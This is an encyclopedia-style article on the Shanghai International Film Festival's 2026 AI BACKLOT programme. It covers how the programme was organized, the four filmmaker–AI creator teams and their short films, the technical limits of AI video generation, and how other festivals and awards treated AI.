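# AI BACKLOT: the Shanghai International Film Festival's experiment in making films with AI

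## The festival, the company and the technology

AI BACKLOT (in Chinese AI片场, "AI film set") was a section of the Shanghai International Film Festival (SIFF) in June 2026. The festival launched it with the AI company MiniMax. Four teams of filmmakers and specialists in AI-generated video each had a month to make a short film. The organizers then opened the teams' prompts, discarded footage and working records to the public and to university observers.

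### The festival and its partner

SIFF is one of the largest film festivals in Asia, according to Sixth Tone's *At the Shanghai Film Festival, AI Gets Its Mainstream Break*. The Shanghai International Film and TV Festival Center organizes it, along with a television festival that in 2026 opened the day after the film festival closed. For the 28th edition, which ran from June 12 to 21, filmmakers from 125 countries and regions submitted about 4,100 films, a record. The organizers judged roughly 3,000 of these eligible for competition and planned more than 1,500 screenings of over 420 films, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *2026 Shanghai International Film & TV Festival set for June* (2026).

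According to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai International Film Festival entries surpass 4,000, set new record* (2026), SIFF is also the only "A-list" festival in China accredited by the International Federation of Film Producers Associations. "A-list" is an informal label for competitive festivals open to films of every kind, such as Cannes, Berlin and Venice. Under the call for entries in NetEase's *2026年第28届上海国际电影节启动全球征片*, a feature that has already competed at another accredited festival of this type cannot enter SIFF's main competition for the Golden Goblet. The call covers five competitions: features, new Asian directors, documentaries, animation and shorts. AI BACKLOT was separate and had its own open call.

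MiniMax is a Shanghai company that develops AI models for text, images, video and sound. According to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai AI company launches open-source model* (2025), it released MiniMax-M1, an open-source language model for reasoning tasks, in June 2025, and within days added a video model called Hailuo 02 and an agent, which is a program that carries out tasks in several steps. Hailuo AI, the company's platform for generating video and other media, was the named co-organizer of AI BACKLOT and gave the teams technical support, according to Lingang government's *Shanghai International Film Festival launches AI project*.

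During the public event, MiniMax launched MiniMax Hub, a desktop program that brings scripting, images, video, sound and editing into one workspace. The company says the four teams used Hub as their core platform during the month of production. MiniMax was both a partner in the experiment and the supplier of the tools under observation. Hollywood studios were already suing it over copyright at the time.

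### How a scene is made

A video generation model is an AI system that produces a short clip from a text description, reference images or existing footage. A scene needs several clips and a lot of ordinary film work. Sun Bin, deputy dean of the film school whose staff observed AI BACKLOT, told Sixth Tone that the job still includes writing the script, checking facts, building characters and settings, and keeping the characters consistent.

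In a simple scene, a woman comes into a dark kitchen, finds a letter and reads it. Someone writes the script and breaks it into shots, since the model usually works on one shot at a time. The team then prepares its visual assets, which are approved still images of the woman from several angles, of the kitchen and of the letter. It uses these images as references for every later shot.

For each shot, a team member writes a prompt, the text and settings that tell the model what to generate. For the discovery of the letter, the prompt might specify a close view of the table, a hand entering from the left, blue light from a window and a length of six seconds, with the approved picture of the letter attached. A team can also film actors performing the scene and have the model redraw the footage in a new setting or style, as one of the AI BACKLOT teams did.

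The team runs the prompt several times and compares the results. Chinese users call this 抽卡, "drawing cards", after games that sell packs of random cards. Each draw costs credits, the prepaid units a platform charges for an image or clip, whether or not the result is good. Visitors to AI BACKLOT wanted to know how the teams wrote their prompts and how many credits they had spent, according to Yicai's *当AI助力年轻人撬动资本，电影艺术该如何捍卫？* (2026), a Chinese financial news report.

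The team then chooses among the versions. A version may fail because the hand has an extra finger, the letter grows as the camera approaches, or the woman's eyes rest a little to one side of the page. If no version will do, the team changes the prompt, the reference picture or the shot itself. An editor trims the chosen clips, perhaps keeping two seconds out of six, and joins them. Dialogue, effects and music, whether recorded or generated by a model, must fit the finished cut.

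SIFF asked each team for a film of more than five minutes. If shots last four seconds on average, five minutes takes 75 of them. If one generated clip in five is usable (a rate chosen only for illustration), the team has to generate about 375 clips, and at one in twenty it has to generate about 1,500. The success rate therefore matters at least as much to the budget as the price of a single clip, and viewers can't work it out from the finished film.

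### Why clips are short, variable and hard to match

Draws vary because of how most current video models work. In training, engineers add random noise to real footage and teach a neural network to estimate the noise they added. To make a new clip, the model starts from pure noise with the dimensions of a video and removes a little of it at a time, guided by the prompt at every step. In the simplest case, the finished clip is a function *G*(*z*, *c*) of the starting noise *z* and the prompt and settings *c*. A second draw keeps *c* and changes *z*, so the result is different.

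A user who can fix *z*, usually by entering a number called a seed, should get the same clip again from the same model. But a small change in the prompt can shift everything else in the frame, so a director who wants the same take with the head turning half a second later may get a different take. Tools that edit an existing clip reduce the problem. Language also adds variation, because "a woman in a dark kitchen" accurately describes countless different pictures and the model has to fill in whatever the words leave open.

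Clips are short largely because longer ones take much more computation. A six-second clip might have 24 frames a second, each 1,280 by 720 pixels. One common design compresses the video by a factor of four in time and eight in both width and height, then divides each compressed frame into blocks of two by two. This leaves 36 frames of 80 by 45 blocks, or about 130,000 blocks in all. To keep the motion coherent, the model compares every block with every other, which makes some 17 billion pairs, and repeats this many times for a single clip. A twelve-second clip has twice as many blocks and four times as many pairs. Developers have found ways to skip some of the comparisons, but this often makes the video less coherent.

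Developers commonly cut training material into single shots, which adds to the difficulty. Users can extend a clip by using its last frame as the first frame of the next, but small errors carry over and grow.

Commercial decisions play a part too. Huang Lei, a director on one of the four teams, told Yicai that platforms divide their computing power among the general public and do not design their models for film professionals. In his experience, a wide shot with several live performers was likely to disappoint, and he wanted to be able to buy more computing power for a single difficult shot.

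Consistency means that people, objects and spaces stay the same within a shot and from one shot to the next. It is easier to achieve within a shot, because the model works on all the frames together. But a typical video model has no separate plan of the space it shows. If the camera pans away from a kitchen cupboard and back, the model has to reproduce the cupboard from what it has inferred about the rest of the clip.

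The problem is worse between shots, since each clip starts from fresh noise and only the prompt and the reference pictures connect them. A picture of the woman's face in daylight doesn't show how the back of her head looks by lamplight, so the model generates something plausible, which may be different the next time. This is why teams put so much work into visual assets before they generate any video. The tools have improved, though. The director Zhang Chiyu, who tried AI filmmaking with several colleagues two years before AI BACKLOT, recalled in Yicai that keeping a character the same was then close to impossible. By 2026, in Zhang's view, AI could tell a fairly complete story.

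### What other festivals and awards were doing

Tong Ying, deputy director of the festival center, presented AI BACKLOT as a departure from what other festivals did. Tong told Yicai that most festivals either invite and judge AI-generated films or hold a hackathon, a contest in which participants make something within a fixed and usually short time. Tong also said SIFF wanted to leave behind attitudes such as resisting AI, waiting, or avoiding the subject for fear of controversy.

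The World AI Film Festival held its second edition in Cannes on April 21 and 22, 2026 (Formatbiz, *Celebration of AI Films in Cannes*, 2026). *Cannes AI film festival raises eyebrows* (Booth, 2026) reports that the festival received 5,000 entries, up from 1,000 a year earlier. The AI Film Festival run by the company Artefact drew 265 entries from 52 countries and required the use of AI in pre-production, production and post-production. Because both festivals are devoted to AI, they show little about how a general festival handles AI alongside its other concerns.

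Cannes is a better test of Tong's description, and it does not fit it well. Caligari's *Cannes' Marché du Film bets on digital creators* reports that the festival's film market scheduled an invitation-only AI for Talent Summit for May 2026, a conference with no contest, where film and technology executives were to discuss production workflows, ethics and education. The festival also signed a multiyear partnership with Meta and showed Steven Soderbergh's documentary *John Lennon: The Last Interview*, for which he had used Meta's tools to create surreal images. Most critics there disliked the choice, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday (2026).

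Reports disagree on whether Cannes banned AI from its main competition. Several said it had, including Booth's in April and Halliwell's for Reuters on May 12, which stated that the festival "does not allow generative AI in competition". The Associated Press story in Newsday said that Cannes was issuing no decree against AI in its selections, "for now".

The Cannes festival's own rules are more consistent with the Associated Press's account. *Feature Films in Official Selection*, the festival's regulations for 2026, has fourteen articles on such matters as premieres, French cinema release, subtitles and rights, and none of them mentions AI. Article 2 gives the festival sole discretion over selection, so it could turn down an AI-generated film without a specific rule.

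The talk of a ban may go back to a press conference on April 9. According to Brăteanu's *The Cannes Film Festival will not allow artificial intelligence to influence cinematography*, Cannes president Iris Knobloch said there that the festival refused to let AI dictate the norms of cinema and that AI can imitate but never feel. Booth quotes almost the same line about imitation and feeling as the festival's reason for the ban. Screen Daily's (2026) account of the press conference includes a remark by Knobloch about the age of AI but mentions no new rule.

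Thierry Frémaux, who heads the selection, had sounded more relaxed two weeks earlier. He told Keslassy (2026), in *Cannes Chief Thierry Frémaux on Hollywood Cutbacks, Festival Politics and Industry Upheaval*, that AI would "become normalized and integrated", and expressed solidarity with screenwriters and actors who feared its misuse. Cannes seems to have had a publicly stated reluctance about AI in competition, which its selectors could apply film by film. Soderbergh's documentary screened out of competition, so its selection does not show how the selectors would have treated an AI-assisted film submitted to compete for the Palme d'Or.

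The major American awards had more written rules on AI. In 2025 the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences, which awards the Oscars, added a clause stating that AI tools "neither help nor harm" a film's chances (*Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 98th Oscars*). Its *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 99th Oscars* (2026) limits acting awards to roles "demonstrably performed by humans with their consent" and requires screenplays to have human authors. The Academy may also ask a film's makers how they used generative AI and what humans contributed. A film with AI-generated scenery can therefore still compete, but a synthetic actor in it cannot win for the performance.

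The Golden Globes went further on disclosure. Under their May 2026 rule, every submission must declare any generative AI used in the production, including changes to a performer's face or voice, and a committee reviews the declaration, according to the text in The A.V. Club. The rule allows AI as long as human creative direction, artistic judgment and authorship remain primary.

The Oscars and the Golden Globes accept films made partly with AI but reserve certain credits or responsibilities for people. Cannes was more hostile to AI in its statements than in its regulations, and none of the three has rejected it outright.

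SIFF's position on AI had been open and rather undefined. *From Innovation to Regulation* (Wu, 2025) compared the programming, jury statements and official rules of SIFF and the Beijing festival with those of Cannes and Berlin. It concluded that the European festivals had begun to set criteria for originality, transparency and creative agency, while the Chinese ones were still exploring and lacked institutional clarity. The Cannes regulations did not mention AI a year later, which suggests that the paper overstated the European festivals' progress.

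The conditions for SIFF's 2026 feature competition cover completion date, premiere status, running time and projection format, but not AI. SIFF had taken an interest in AI films before AI BACKLOT. The Shanghai Municipal Government described the festival's 2026 programme as promising a "continued focus" on them. Sixth Tone nonetheless counts AI BACKLOT as the festival's first programme centred on AI.

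Tong's distinction needs one more qualification, since AI BACKLOT used both formats it was supposed to improve on. It selected participants through an open call, and its public event included what was effectively a hackathon, a challenge to make a video within six hours.

### Observing the process

The festival's more defensible claim to novelty is its plan to document how the films were made. City News Service's *Shanghai Film Festival Launches AI Filmmaking Lab to Test Real Production Workflows* (2026) reports that the organizers planned to archive workflows, creative decisions, budgets and even discarded material as case studies. "We are not only focused on the final production," Tong told the news service. The June exhibits included original footage, storyboards, prompts and revisions, according to the festival's press release, *SIFF Launches "AI BACKLOT"* (PR Newswire, 2026).

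A competition jury has much less information. Booth recounts that a short whose main characters closely resembled Wallace and Gromit reached the shortlist at the World AI Film Festival before the organizers decided neither to screen it nor to give it an award. Viewers could see the resemblance, but they couldn't tell from the film whether the filmmaker had asked for it in a prompt, supplied pictures of the characters or simply accepted what the model produced. A jury would need to know this to assign responsibility.

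Skill and expense are also hard to judge from the finished film. A fluent ten-second shot might be the first attempt or the two-hundredth. An actor's expression might come from a model or from a real performance that a model has redrawn. With a team's prompts and rejected versions in order, an observer can see which problems the team solved with better prompts, which it solved by generating the shot again, and where it gave up and changed the story to suit the tool.

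Such records have weaknesses. The teams kept them knowing that the public would see them. A prompt log also leaves out much of what a director does, because it may not record why the director preferred one version to another. At AI BACKLOT people could ask, since the teams worked at open desks with their screens on display, and academic observers followed the production. The Academy and the Golden Globes now face similar questions about who did what in a film, and they will mostly have to rely on what producers choose to tell them.

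## How the programme was organized and what followed

### From the open call to the press release

The festival began the AI BACKLOT programme in March 2026, and Chinese outlets that publish in English covered the start of production in mid-May. PR Newswire distributed the festival's English press release on June 19, five days after the four films premiered and four days after the public set closed. Its headline announces a launch, so readers abroad could easily mistake June for the starting date.

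The programme began with a 43-day open call to filmmakers and AI creators worldwide. Nearly 500 people from seven countries and regions applied. More than 60 percent of them were born in the 1990s or 2000s, according to 王 (2026), in *转型期的全球影视产业，如何链接未来*, an article for the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Bao. The organizers chose 22 finalists, including film directors, screenwriters, AI directors and digital artists. The only detail Tang (2026) gives about the selection, in *Shanghai Int'l Film Festival Launches AI Film Studio*, is that industry professionals made it.

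The finalists met in person for the first time on May 12. 孙 (2026) reported in the Xinmin Evening News article *“AI片场”探索“1+1”的答案* that they introduced themselves, talked to one another in rotation and then pitched in combinations. They had about two hours to find a partner, and one guest compared it to a long-distance couple meeting for the first time, according to Shanghai Observer's *“AI片场”单元丨不旁观、不焦虑* (2026). The 22 finalists chose their own partners and could form at most eleven pairs, but only four pairs went on to make a film, so the pitches also served as a selection round.

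The four teams were complete by the afternoon of May 13, and the festival presented them the same day at a library in Lingang, a new district on Shanghai's southeastern coast. City News Service dates the start of production to May 12, but the Lingang government and most other accounts give May 13. At the ceremony, Lingang's virtual mascot, α-lin, announced the creative brief. The brief's only requirement was that the films start from "true feelings" (真情实感), with no set subject or story.

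The open brief suited an experiment, but it makes the four films hard to compare. The teams chose different stories and styles, so if one team needed more attempts than another, the story may be as much the reason as the working method.

On June 13, a month after production began, AI creators walked the red carpet at the festival's Golden Goblet ceremony. The films premiered on the evening of June 14 in a hotel ballroom, where the university observers also released their report. According to 王, the whole process from the call to the finished films took no more than three months.

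### Eight people in four teams

Each team had one filmmaker and one AI creator, a format the festival called "1+1". Shanghai Observer lists the members. The English film titles below are literal translations.

| Team | Filmmaker | AI creator | Film |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightcone (光锥) | Huang Lei, director | Wu Hankun, actor | 我能 ("I Can") |
| N.I. (能工智人) | Wang Ze, director and screenwriter | Li Xinxin, film student | 愿力司 ("The Bureau of Wishes") |
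| Tri-Head (三头怪) | Yu Xi, screenwriter | Li Zheyan | Title apparently not reported |
| Bicycle Kids (自行车上的小屁孩儿) | Hou Zuxin, director, screenwriter and documentary maker | Mark Wachholz, German writer and AI director | 活下来的碎片 ("The Fragments That Survived") |

The press release presents Lightcone, N.I., Tri-Head and Bicycle Kids as the titles of the films, but they are the names of the teams. (The Chinese name of N.I. rearranges the four characters of 人工智能, "artificial intelligence".) The release also calls all four teams "cross-border", but Shanghai Observer cites only Bicycle Kids, which has a German member, as an example of work across cultures.

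A more consequential mistake is to put all 22 finalists into the four teams, as Tang, 王, Sixth Tone and Cover News's *走进AI片场打开另一种可能性* (2026) do. Cover News also says the 22 came from seven countries, but that figure describes the applicants. Jiemian's *电影行业离AI制作还有多远？* (2026) describes one filmmaker and one AI creator in each team, working at the same long table, which matches the eight names in Shanghai Observer. The other 14 finalists did not make a film in the programme.

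The difference matters if AI BACKLOT is used as evidence about labour. Counting twenty-two people instead of eight would nearly triple the apparent work, from two people per film to five or six. Even eight is not a full count, because the teams could bring in outside help. Lightcone, for instance, hired a professional composer.

The filmmakers and AI creators were also less separate than the format suggests. Wu had acted in *Creation of the Gods*, a big-budget Chinese fantasy film, and had won prizes for his AI work. Li had studied visual effects as an undergraduate. Wachholz had written novels and made games before starting with AI three years earlier. He told Jiefang Daily (*上影节首推全新单元*, 2026) that he applied because he wanted to work with real filmmakers and at a more traditional festival. His case fits the aim of bringing two separate groups together, but Wu and Li were already familiar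 with both. The results therefore show little about what a filmmaker could do with an AI specialist who knew nothing about film.

### The panel, the observers and the record

The director Huang Jianxin, dean of the film school at Xiamen University, had the title of initiator and led the supervising panel. Its other members were Gong Bo, Mu Deyuan, Yu Baimei and Zhang Chiyu. Gong heads the China Research Institute of Film Science and Technology, which is working on national standards for AI in film. Yu, a director and screenwriter, studied computer science and did a graduation project related to AI about thirty years ago. Zhang, also a director, was making an animated feature based on the game *Honor of Kings*. The panel advised the teams on visual expression, technical choices and industry practice.

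A separate group from the School of Theatre, Film and Television at the Communication University of China followed the month of production to study how the teams made their films, and wrote the observers' report. The panel's job was to help with the films. Sixth Tone merges the panel and the observers into one "academic team" of directors, producers and professors.

Li Xinxin of N.I., one of the people the observers studied, was a master's student at their school. No account suggests that this affected the report.

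For the planned archive of workflows, decisions, budgets and discards, the teams also had to note who did what and to review afterwards what they had learned. The organizers wanted the record to answer a set of practical questions, which 孙 lists:

- Are prompts changing the way screenwriters work?
- How does a director choose between several versions of the same shot?
- How can a team create a sense of camerawork without a camera?
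- Does AI reduce costs, or does it only change what the money is spent on?
- How should an AI production divide its work and budget, and where are its commercial limits?

These questions are more useful than whether AI can make a good film, and some of them can be answered from logs. A budget can show where money went, but no team made its film twice, so the organizers had to rely on the filmmakers' own estimates of what the same film would have cost without AI.

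### The public set and the honours

The festival published the schedule on June 10 under the slogan "AI enters the set, and the creator is still the lead", according to Shanghai Observer's *第28届上海国际电影节“AI片场”活动日程发布* (2026). On June 14 and 15 it opened the set to the public on the fourth floor of the Shanghai Film Art Center, its main venue. The space covered about 800 square metres and was dimly lit, with red and blue neon tubes. The teams sat on a raised platform that reporters compared to a fighting ring, under banners inviting visitors to ask questions and try things out.

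Visitors could open a team's workflow on its computers to see individual shots and how much computation each had used. Elsewhere on the floor they could try the tools themselves. The set was also a trade exhibition, with displays of computing services and hardware and an area where independent developers could show their tools to guests and investors. Asus supplied the official computers.

Tong Ying told Jiefang Daily that more than 500 guests had come in the first half day. Shanghai Observer reported a total of nearly a thousand over the two days. When the platform was too crowded, some creators sat on the floor with their laptops and kept talking to visitors. On June 15 the teams also took part in "My Story", the one-day challenge. The historian Yi Zhongtian was among those who supplied story material for it.

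The organizers held workshops next door. They had planned to discuss 10 to 15 topics drawn from the month of production, and gave several sessions deliberately simple titles. At "How many people does it really take to generate an image?", Yu Xi of Tri-Head said that one generated image combines decisions that camera, art, lighting and costume departments would normally make. At "Can everyone make animation now?", N.I. and Zhang Chiyu discussed which skills AI had made less necessary and which new ones it required. Bicycle Kids talked about working across cultures, and Lightcone about realistic human performance. The law firm JunHe gave a session on legal risks, and the programme also covered government support for AI production.

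The section had no jury scores. According to Shanghai Observer, Huang Jianxin explained that AI was still far from the stage at which people should look only at the work. The festival nevertheless gave two honours at the premiere, to N.I. for "visual exploration" and to Bicycle Kids for "industry exploration".

Jiefang Daily reports the honours but not who chose the winners or by what criteria. Two of the four teams were honoured, and the titles are broad. "Industry exploration", for example, could refer to the film, the working method or the pair's commercial prospects. The honours are therefore better treated as encouragement than as a ranking of the four films.

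### Why Shanghai backed it

新民周刊 (2026), a Shanghai weekly, explains the festival's own interest in AI by arguing that a festival of its rank has to follow changes in the industry and look for new directions as well as show films. AI BACKLOT was one of several technology programmes that year, along with a workshop for films shot on phones and a series of virtual-reality premieres.

Competition between festivals may have been one reason for the programme. A visitor to the set surnamed Zhou, a doctoral student in film management in Macau, told Jiefang Daily that the producers' federation had reclassified festivals, putting specialized ones such as Annecy in the top category. Zhou expected festivals to need a clearer identity as a result, and suggested that Shanghai could find one in new technology. The festival has not given this as a reason.

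The city's interest was more openly economic. 王 writes that the festival aims to make Shanghai a model for the digital transformation of the film industry, and that combining film and technology could become new "infrastructure" for the business. Zhang Rui (2026), in *Shanghai film festival debuts AI filmmaking unit*, likewise reports that Shanghai wants to become a center for this transformation. The programme brought nearly 500 mostly young applicants to the attention of local companies, which served this aim even if none of the four films was very good.

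Lingang, one of two parts of the city involved, hosted the launch in May and appears in the official announcements as "industry partner". According to the press release, AI BACKLOT was backed by "Lingang New Area digital cultural policies", but the release does not specify the policies or any sum of money. It is therefore unclear whether Lingang paid for part of the production, offered the participants incentives to settle there, or mainly provided a venue and publicity.

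The plans in Songjiang, a district in the southwest, were more concrete. On June 12, the festival's opening day, officials and companies there presented new services for the 上海科技影都, a film technology district. 第一财经's *当AI全面嵌入电影制作，下一个独立片种会是AI电影吗* (2026) lists five platforms:

- a center for trading copyright in short dramas, which are serials with very short episodes, made mostly for phones
- a public service for producing interactive short dramas with AI
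- a platform that uses AI to develop online content and its creators
- a general workspace for AI-assisted creative production
- a platform that links AI-generated film and television to tourism.

A state-owned studio group also announced partnerships for datasets, language collections and AI agents, and a new label presented its AI-made short dramas. Most of this activity concerned short drama, online content and tourism, where producers can already sell AI-generated material. Less of it involved feature films, the main business of a festival like SIFF.

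AI BACKLOT was not formally part of the Songjiang scheme, but many of the same people attended the Songjiang event. Chen Guo, the director of the festival center, presented AI BACKLOT there as one of the year's innovations. Huang Jianxin, Gong Bo and executives from MiniMax and Asus took part in the discussions. The programme and the district's scheme seem to be parts of one policy, in which the festival finds and publicizes young creators and the districts offer them services and a reason to stay.

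### What followed

On June 16, the day after the public set closed, Jiefang Daily reported that five finalist teams were interested in starting businesses in Shanghai and had begun discussions, and that the four teams that made the films were also in contact about possible commercial projects. Zhang Rui attributes the same statement to Tong Ying, in a slightly stronger English version in which the four teams "are in talks with commercial projects".

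These are early expressions of interest reported by the organizer, and Tong named no team, client or sum. The figure of five is also puzzling because the programme produced only four teams. At least one of the five must have come from the finalists who were not selected. It may have been a pair that pitched together in May or an existing group, but neither report explains this. If the figure is right, the selection process may have served the city's aims as much as the films did.

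Even a verifiable success would be hard to credit to the programme, as Li Xinxin's career shows. Yicai reported that by June 24 she was running an animation studio and hoped to make an animated feature. But she had won an AI-video competition before AI BACKLOT began, and Yicai does not attribute the studio to the programme. Taking part probably helped her reputation, but she might well have opened the studio anyway.

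Tong said SIFF would continue to bring AI and other new production techniques onto film sets, and would connect this work to its film market and its existing support for young filmmakers. That support consists of industry events where newcomers meet partners, awards that give them recognition, and screenings abroad. Tong did not announce a date or budget for a second AI BACKLOT.

A news search covering the period up to December 2026 found no reports of a company formed as a result of the programme, a commission for any of the teams, another screening of the four films or a planned second edition. The latest coverage it found was IT时代网's *上海国际电影节“AI片场”观察报告* (2026), a July 1 article about the observers' report.

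One search can easily miss a small company or a private commission, so finding nothing is weak evidence that nothing happened. It is even weaker evidence against a second edition, because the festival opened its first call in March and, on the same timetable, would not need to announce another until spring 2027. The lack of results counts more against the business claims, because Tong said in June that discussions were already under way. Nearly six months later, one named company or client would have been enough to support the claims, and none has turned up.

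## The animation and the film essay

The two films honoured at the premiere needed very different things from the tools. "The Bureau of Wishes" (愿力司), the animation by Wang Ze and Li Xinxin of team N.I., follows one heroine who has to stay recognizable for seven minutes. "The Fragments That Survived" (活下来的碎片), by Hou Zuxin and Mark Wachholz of Bicycle Kids, has no continuing characters. The animation is also better documented, including counts of script drafts, style tests and versions of a difficult shot.

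### A mother's prayer

The animation's heroine is the Jade Maiden, a strictly rule-abiding junior immortal in the heavenly office of the title. According to Yicai's plot summary, she receives a prayer slip from a mother asking for her own small daughter to die. She then breaks heaven's law by going down to earth to investigate.

Li was in Beijing and Wang in Suzhou, so they worked mostly online. Li told Jiefang Daily that they spent one or two weeks on the script and another one or two on the animation.

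The hardest part of the script was the mother's motive. Li wanted to keep the harsher original premise, while Wang worried that viewers would not feel for her, according to IT时代网. After several rounds they settled on a version that keeps the weight of the tragedy without forcing a change in who lives and dies, a change that could have been ethically contentious. They also argued about how far the Jade Maiden's sacrifice should go, whether to cut secondary characters and where to put a flashback, according to *“AI片场”观察* (2026), the Shanghai news site The Paper's article on the observers' report.

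Accounts of who wrote the script differ. Li told Jiefang Daily that Wang wrote the first version and that the two then took turns revising it, through five or six drafts. IT时代网 reports that Wang wrote a first draft and Li rewrote it, and that her version became the final script. The Paper reports that AI quickly produced the first version of the story. All three accounts could be true if Wang drafted with a language model and Li's last revision was thorough, but none of the articles gives this explanation. Although the festival had recruited Li as the AI creator, she shaped the story as much as the director did.

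### Editing while generating

Once they had a script, Wang and Li ran 50 to 60 style tests before choosing three-dimensional figures against two-dimensional backgrounds in the style of ink-wash painting. The main characters also went through many versions. The pair then put the final character and scene designs in a shared library, which both used to generate video. They were prompting from different cities, and without the library their versions of the heroine would probably have differed.

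They didn't draw storyboards, the sketches that normally show each shot before a film is made. They went from the final script to the assets, planned the shots in their heads and started generating clips. They put each clip into the edit as it arrived and regenerated any that didn't work.

Li told Jiemian how her and Wang's process differed from ordinary 3D animation. In the usual process, separate specialists build the models, define the materials and add the textures, each waiting for the previous step. She and Wang had two steps, making images and then turning them into video. Conventional animators also edit early, but normally with rough drawings or unfinished figures. Wang and Li could judge the rhythm of a scene with nearly finished pictures, and change the plan when they saw a gap.

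Li and Wang worked without drawings, but they did have a plan. Li told Yicai that Wang, whose experience was mostly in live action, strictly controlled the length of each shot in seconds, how the characters moved and which lens aperture the image should imitate. Wang had never made an animation because he couldn't draw, and this method let him use what he knew about directing without drawing anything. It depends on two people having the same film in mind. A larger crew would have needed something on paper, a question the observers' report discusses more generally.

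The pair added dialogue and voices later, then mixed the sound, adjusted the color and exported the film. For the music, Wang gave a model an audio clip as a guide to style, and it generated a new piece within tens of seconds. If he disliked the piece, he ran the model again. A person did the final mix.

### The models' default style

The models tended to produce much the same "globalized" look whatever story Wang and Li put in. Faces drifted toward the proportions of Disney characters and settings toward Hollywood realism, according to China.com.cn's *解读《AI影像融合创制行业观察报告》* (2026), a summary of the observers' report. The summary attributes this to visual conventions in the training data.

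This explanation is plausible given how the models work. A model learns which pictures tend to go with which words, and it fills in whatever a prompt leaves open with something common. If most of the 3D heroines in its training data resemble those of a few American studios, then "a young goddess" will tend to look like one of them. Generating more images from the same prompt doesn't help much, because new starting noise changes the details but the results still cluster around the same type.

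A small test by the Chinese technology outlet 差评 shows similar clustering. *被AI脸包围的我，已经快看吐了* (2026) prompted several leading video models, including MiniMax's Hailuo, twice each for a girl riding a bicycle. Nearly all produced the same face both times, with much the same clothes, background and camera angle. Two attempts at one prompt are not much evidence, and the training data may not be the only cause. For example, a platform that automatically expands short prompts might add the same description every time.

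To pull the pictures away from the model's default look, N.I. gave it ink-wash painting and elements from Dunhuang, a site in northwestern China famous for its Buddhist cave murals. The style tests helped them find a look that would stay consistent, and the fixed assets kept later shots close to it.

The remedy may have worked better for the settings than for the characters. Ink-wash scenery looks very different from Hollywood realism, but the characters stayed three-dimensional, and that is where a Disney-like face is most likely to return. Huang Jianxin, who initiated the programme, told Yicai that a team whose members were born after 2000, evidently N.I., still had technique to polish but had a visual style with flair. This is encouraging, though Huang has reason to speak well of the programme's teams.

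### Cream images and the line-drawing method

In interior scenes, Wang and Li often got pictures that seemed to melt. They called these 奶油镜头, "cream shots", because the image spread "like cream". This blur was a nuisance in a single clip and a bigger problem when they needed several in a row.

Many video models produce only ten-odd seconds at a time. Wang had a scene with three characters that ran past this limit, so the model had to start the next clip with the characters in the same positions, situation and mood as at the end of the previous 15 seconds. He first tried giving the model a screenshot from the previous clip as a reference, but the second clip came out blurrier than the first.

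The screenshot showed where the three characters were, which Wang wanted to keep, but it also had the softness of a generated and compressed video frame. Nothing marked that softness as a mistake, so the model used the whole picture as a guide to how the next clip should look. It reproduced the blur and added more.

A small loss of detail in each clip compounds along a chain of clips and becomes obvious by the end of the scene. If, for illustration, each clip keeps 90 percent of the fine detail in its reference picture, about 59 percent (0.9⁵) is left after five clips.

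Wang's solution, as he described it to Jiemian, was to remove the look of the frame and keep its layout:

1. He took a frame from the previous clip.
2. He converted it into a black-and-white line drawing, which kept the outlines and positions but dropped the color, texture and blur.
3. He used the drawing to generate a new, clean still in the style of the film.
4. He generated the next clip from this still.

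The model got only the composition from the drawing, so it had no blur to copy. Each new clip started from a fresh still, so the loss could no longer build up. In the example above, every clip would keep about 90 percent of the detail, whereas before, the fifth clip kept only 59 percent.

Jiemian reports only some improvement in image quality. A line drawing contains very little about light or expression, and like any single frame, it doesn't show how fast someone was moving or in which direction. The new still is also generated afresh, so a face or a sleeve can change, and the approved assets are needed to keep it consistent. The method therefore probably suits a cut to a new shot better than a movement that must continue without a visible join.

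Line drawings also have uses beyond continuity. At their workshop, Wang and Li presented them as a way to limit the model's randomness, according to Shanghai Observer, and Wang recommended them to a visitor who asked how to stop generated video from looking "dirty". Other participants had the same underlying problem with still images, which tended to get blurrier the more they edited them. Going back to a clean outline is a sensible answer to both, and the main drawback is the extra steps.

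### Twenty-five versions of one shot

Movement was harder to fix. Li told the observers that characters often slid across the ground or had limbs that moved as if detached from the body. The pair went through 25 versions of the central shot, in which the Jade Maiden collects the prayer slip, before they had one they could use, according to The Paper.

China.com.cn compares this with the shooting ratio of conventional films, which it puts at between 5:1 and 15:1. The comparison is unfair to AI because a shooting ratio divides all the footage shot for a film by the length of the finished film, while the 25 versions belong to one important shot. A conventional director may also need far more takes for a difficult stunt than for a man opening a door. A proper comparison would take everything N.I. generated and divide it by the film's 420 seconds, but the published counts don't allow this.

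The number also depends on how long the team was willing to keep trying. MiniMax provided plenty of credits, which, according to Yicai, let the two try things repeatedly. A team paying its own bill might have accepted the tenth version or rewritten the scene, even though Wang estimated that the whole film used only about 20,000 yuan in credits.

The last problem was picture quality on the cinema screen. Li said that the video tools could output only compressed MP4 files at 1080p (1,920 by 1,080 pixels). For the premiere, the pair used separate software to enlarge the picture to 4K, which has about four times as many pixels. Such software can make edges look crisp but can't recover detail that was never in the original, and Li did not consider the result equal to native 4K.

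Color work has a similar limit. Zhang Chiyu, the director on the supervising panel, told Jiemian that AI footage is hard to take into professional color grading because it comes without the layered files that post-production normally uses. With layers, a colorist can adjust the heroine without changing the background, but in a flat video someone has to separate the two first.

Wang told Yicai that the finished film was practically indistinguishable from mature computer-generated effects. That seems generous, given the cream shots and the enlarged picture, though it may be true of the better shots.

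### A photograph and an alley in Beijing

"The Fragments That Survived" is a film essay, a form that follows a line of thought instead of a plot. According to The Paper, Hou and Wachholz used symbolic images to explore memory and identity in the age of AI, and created pictures that would be difficult to shoot in real life.

Huang Jianxin, quoted in Yicai, praised a Beijing–Berlin team for its unexpected angle, which started from Zhuangzi's butterfly dream. In this ancient Chinese story, a man wakes from a dream of being a butterfly and can't tell whether he is now a butterfly dreaming of being a man. The story would suit a film about memory and identity, but Huang did not name the film, and he may have been thinking of the team's entry in the one-day challenge.

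The best-documented image in the collaboration began with an old photograph and a spoken memory of a hutong, one of Beijing's traditional narrow alleys. Wachholz used AI to turn them into a picture. Hou told visitors at the team's workshop that it gave her goosebumps.

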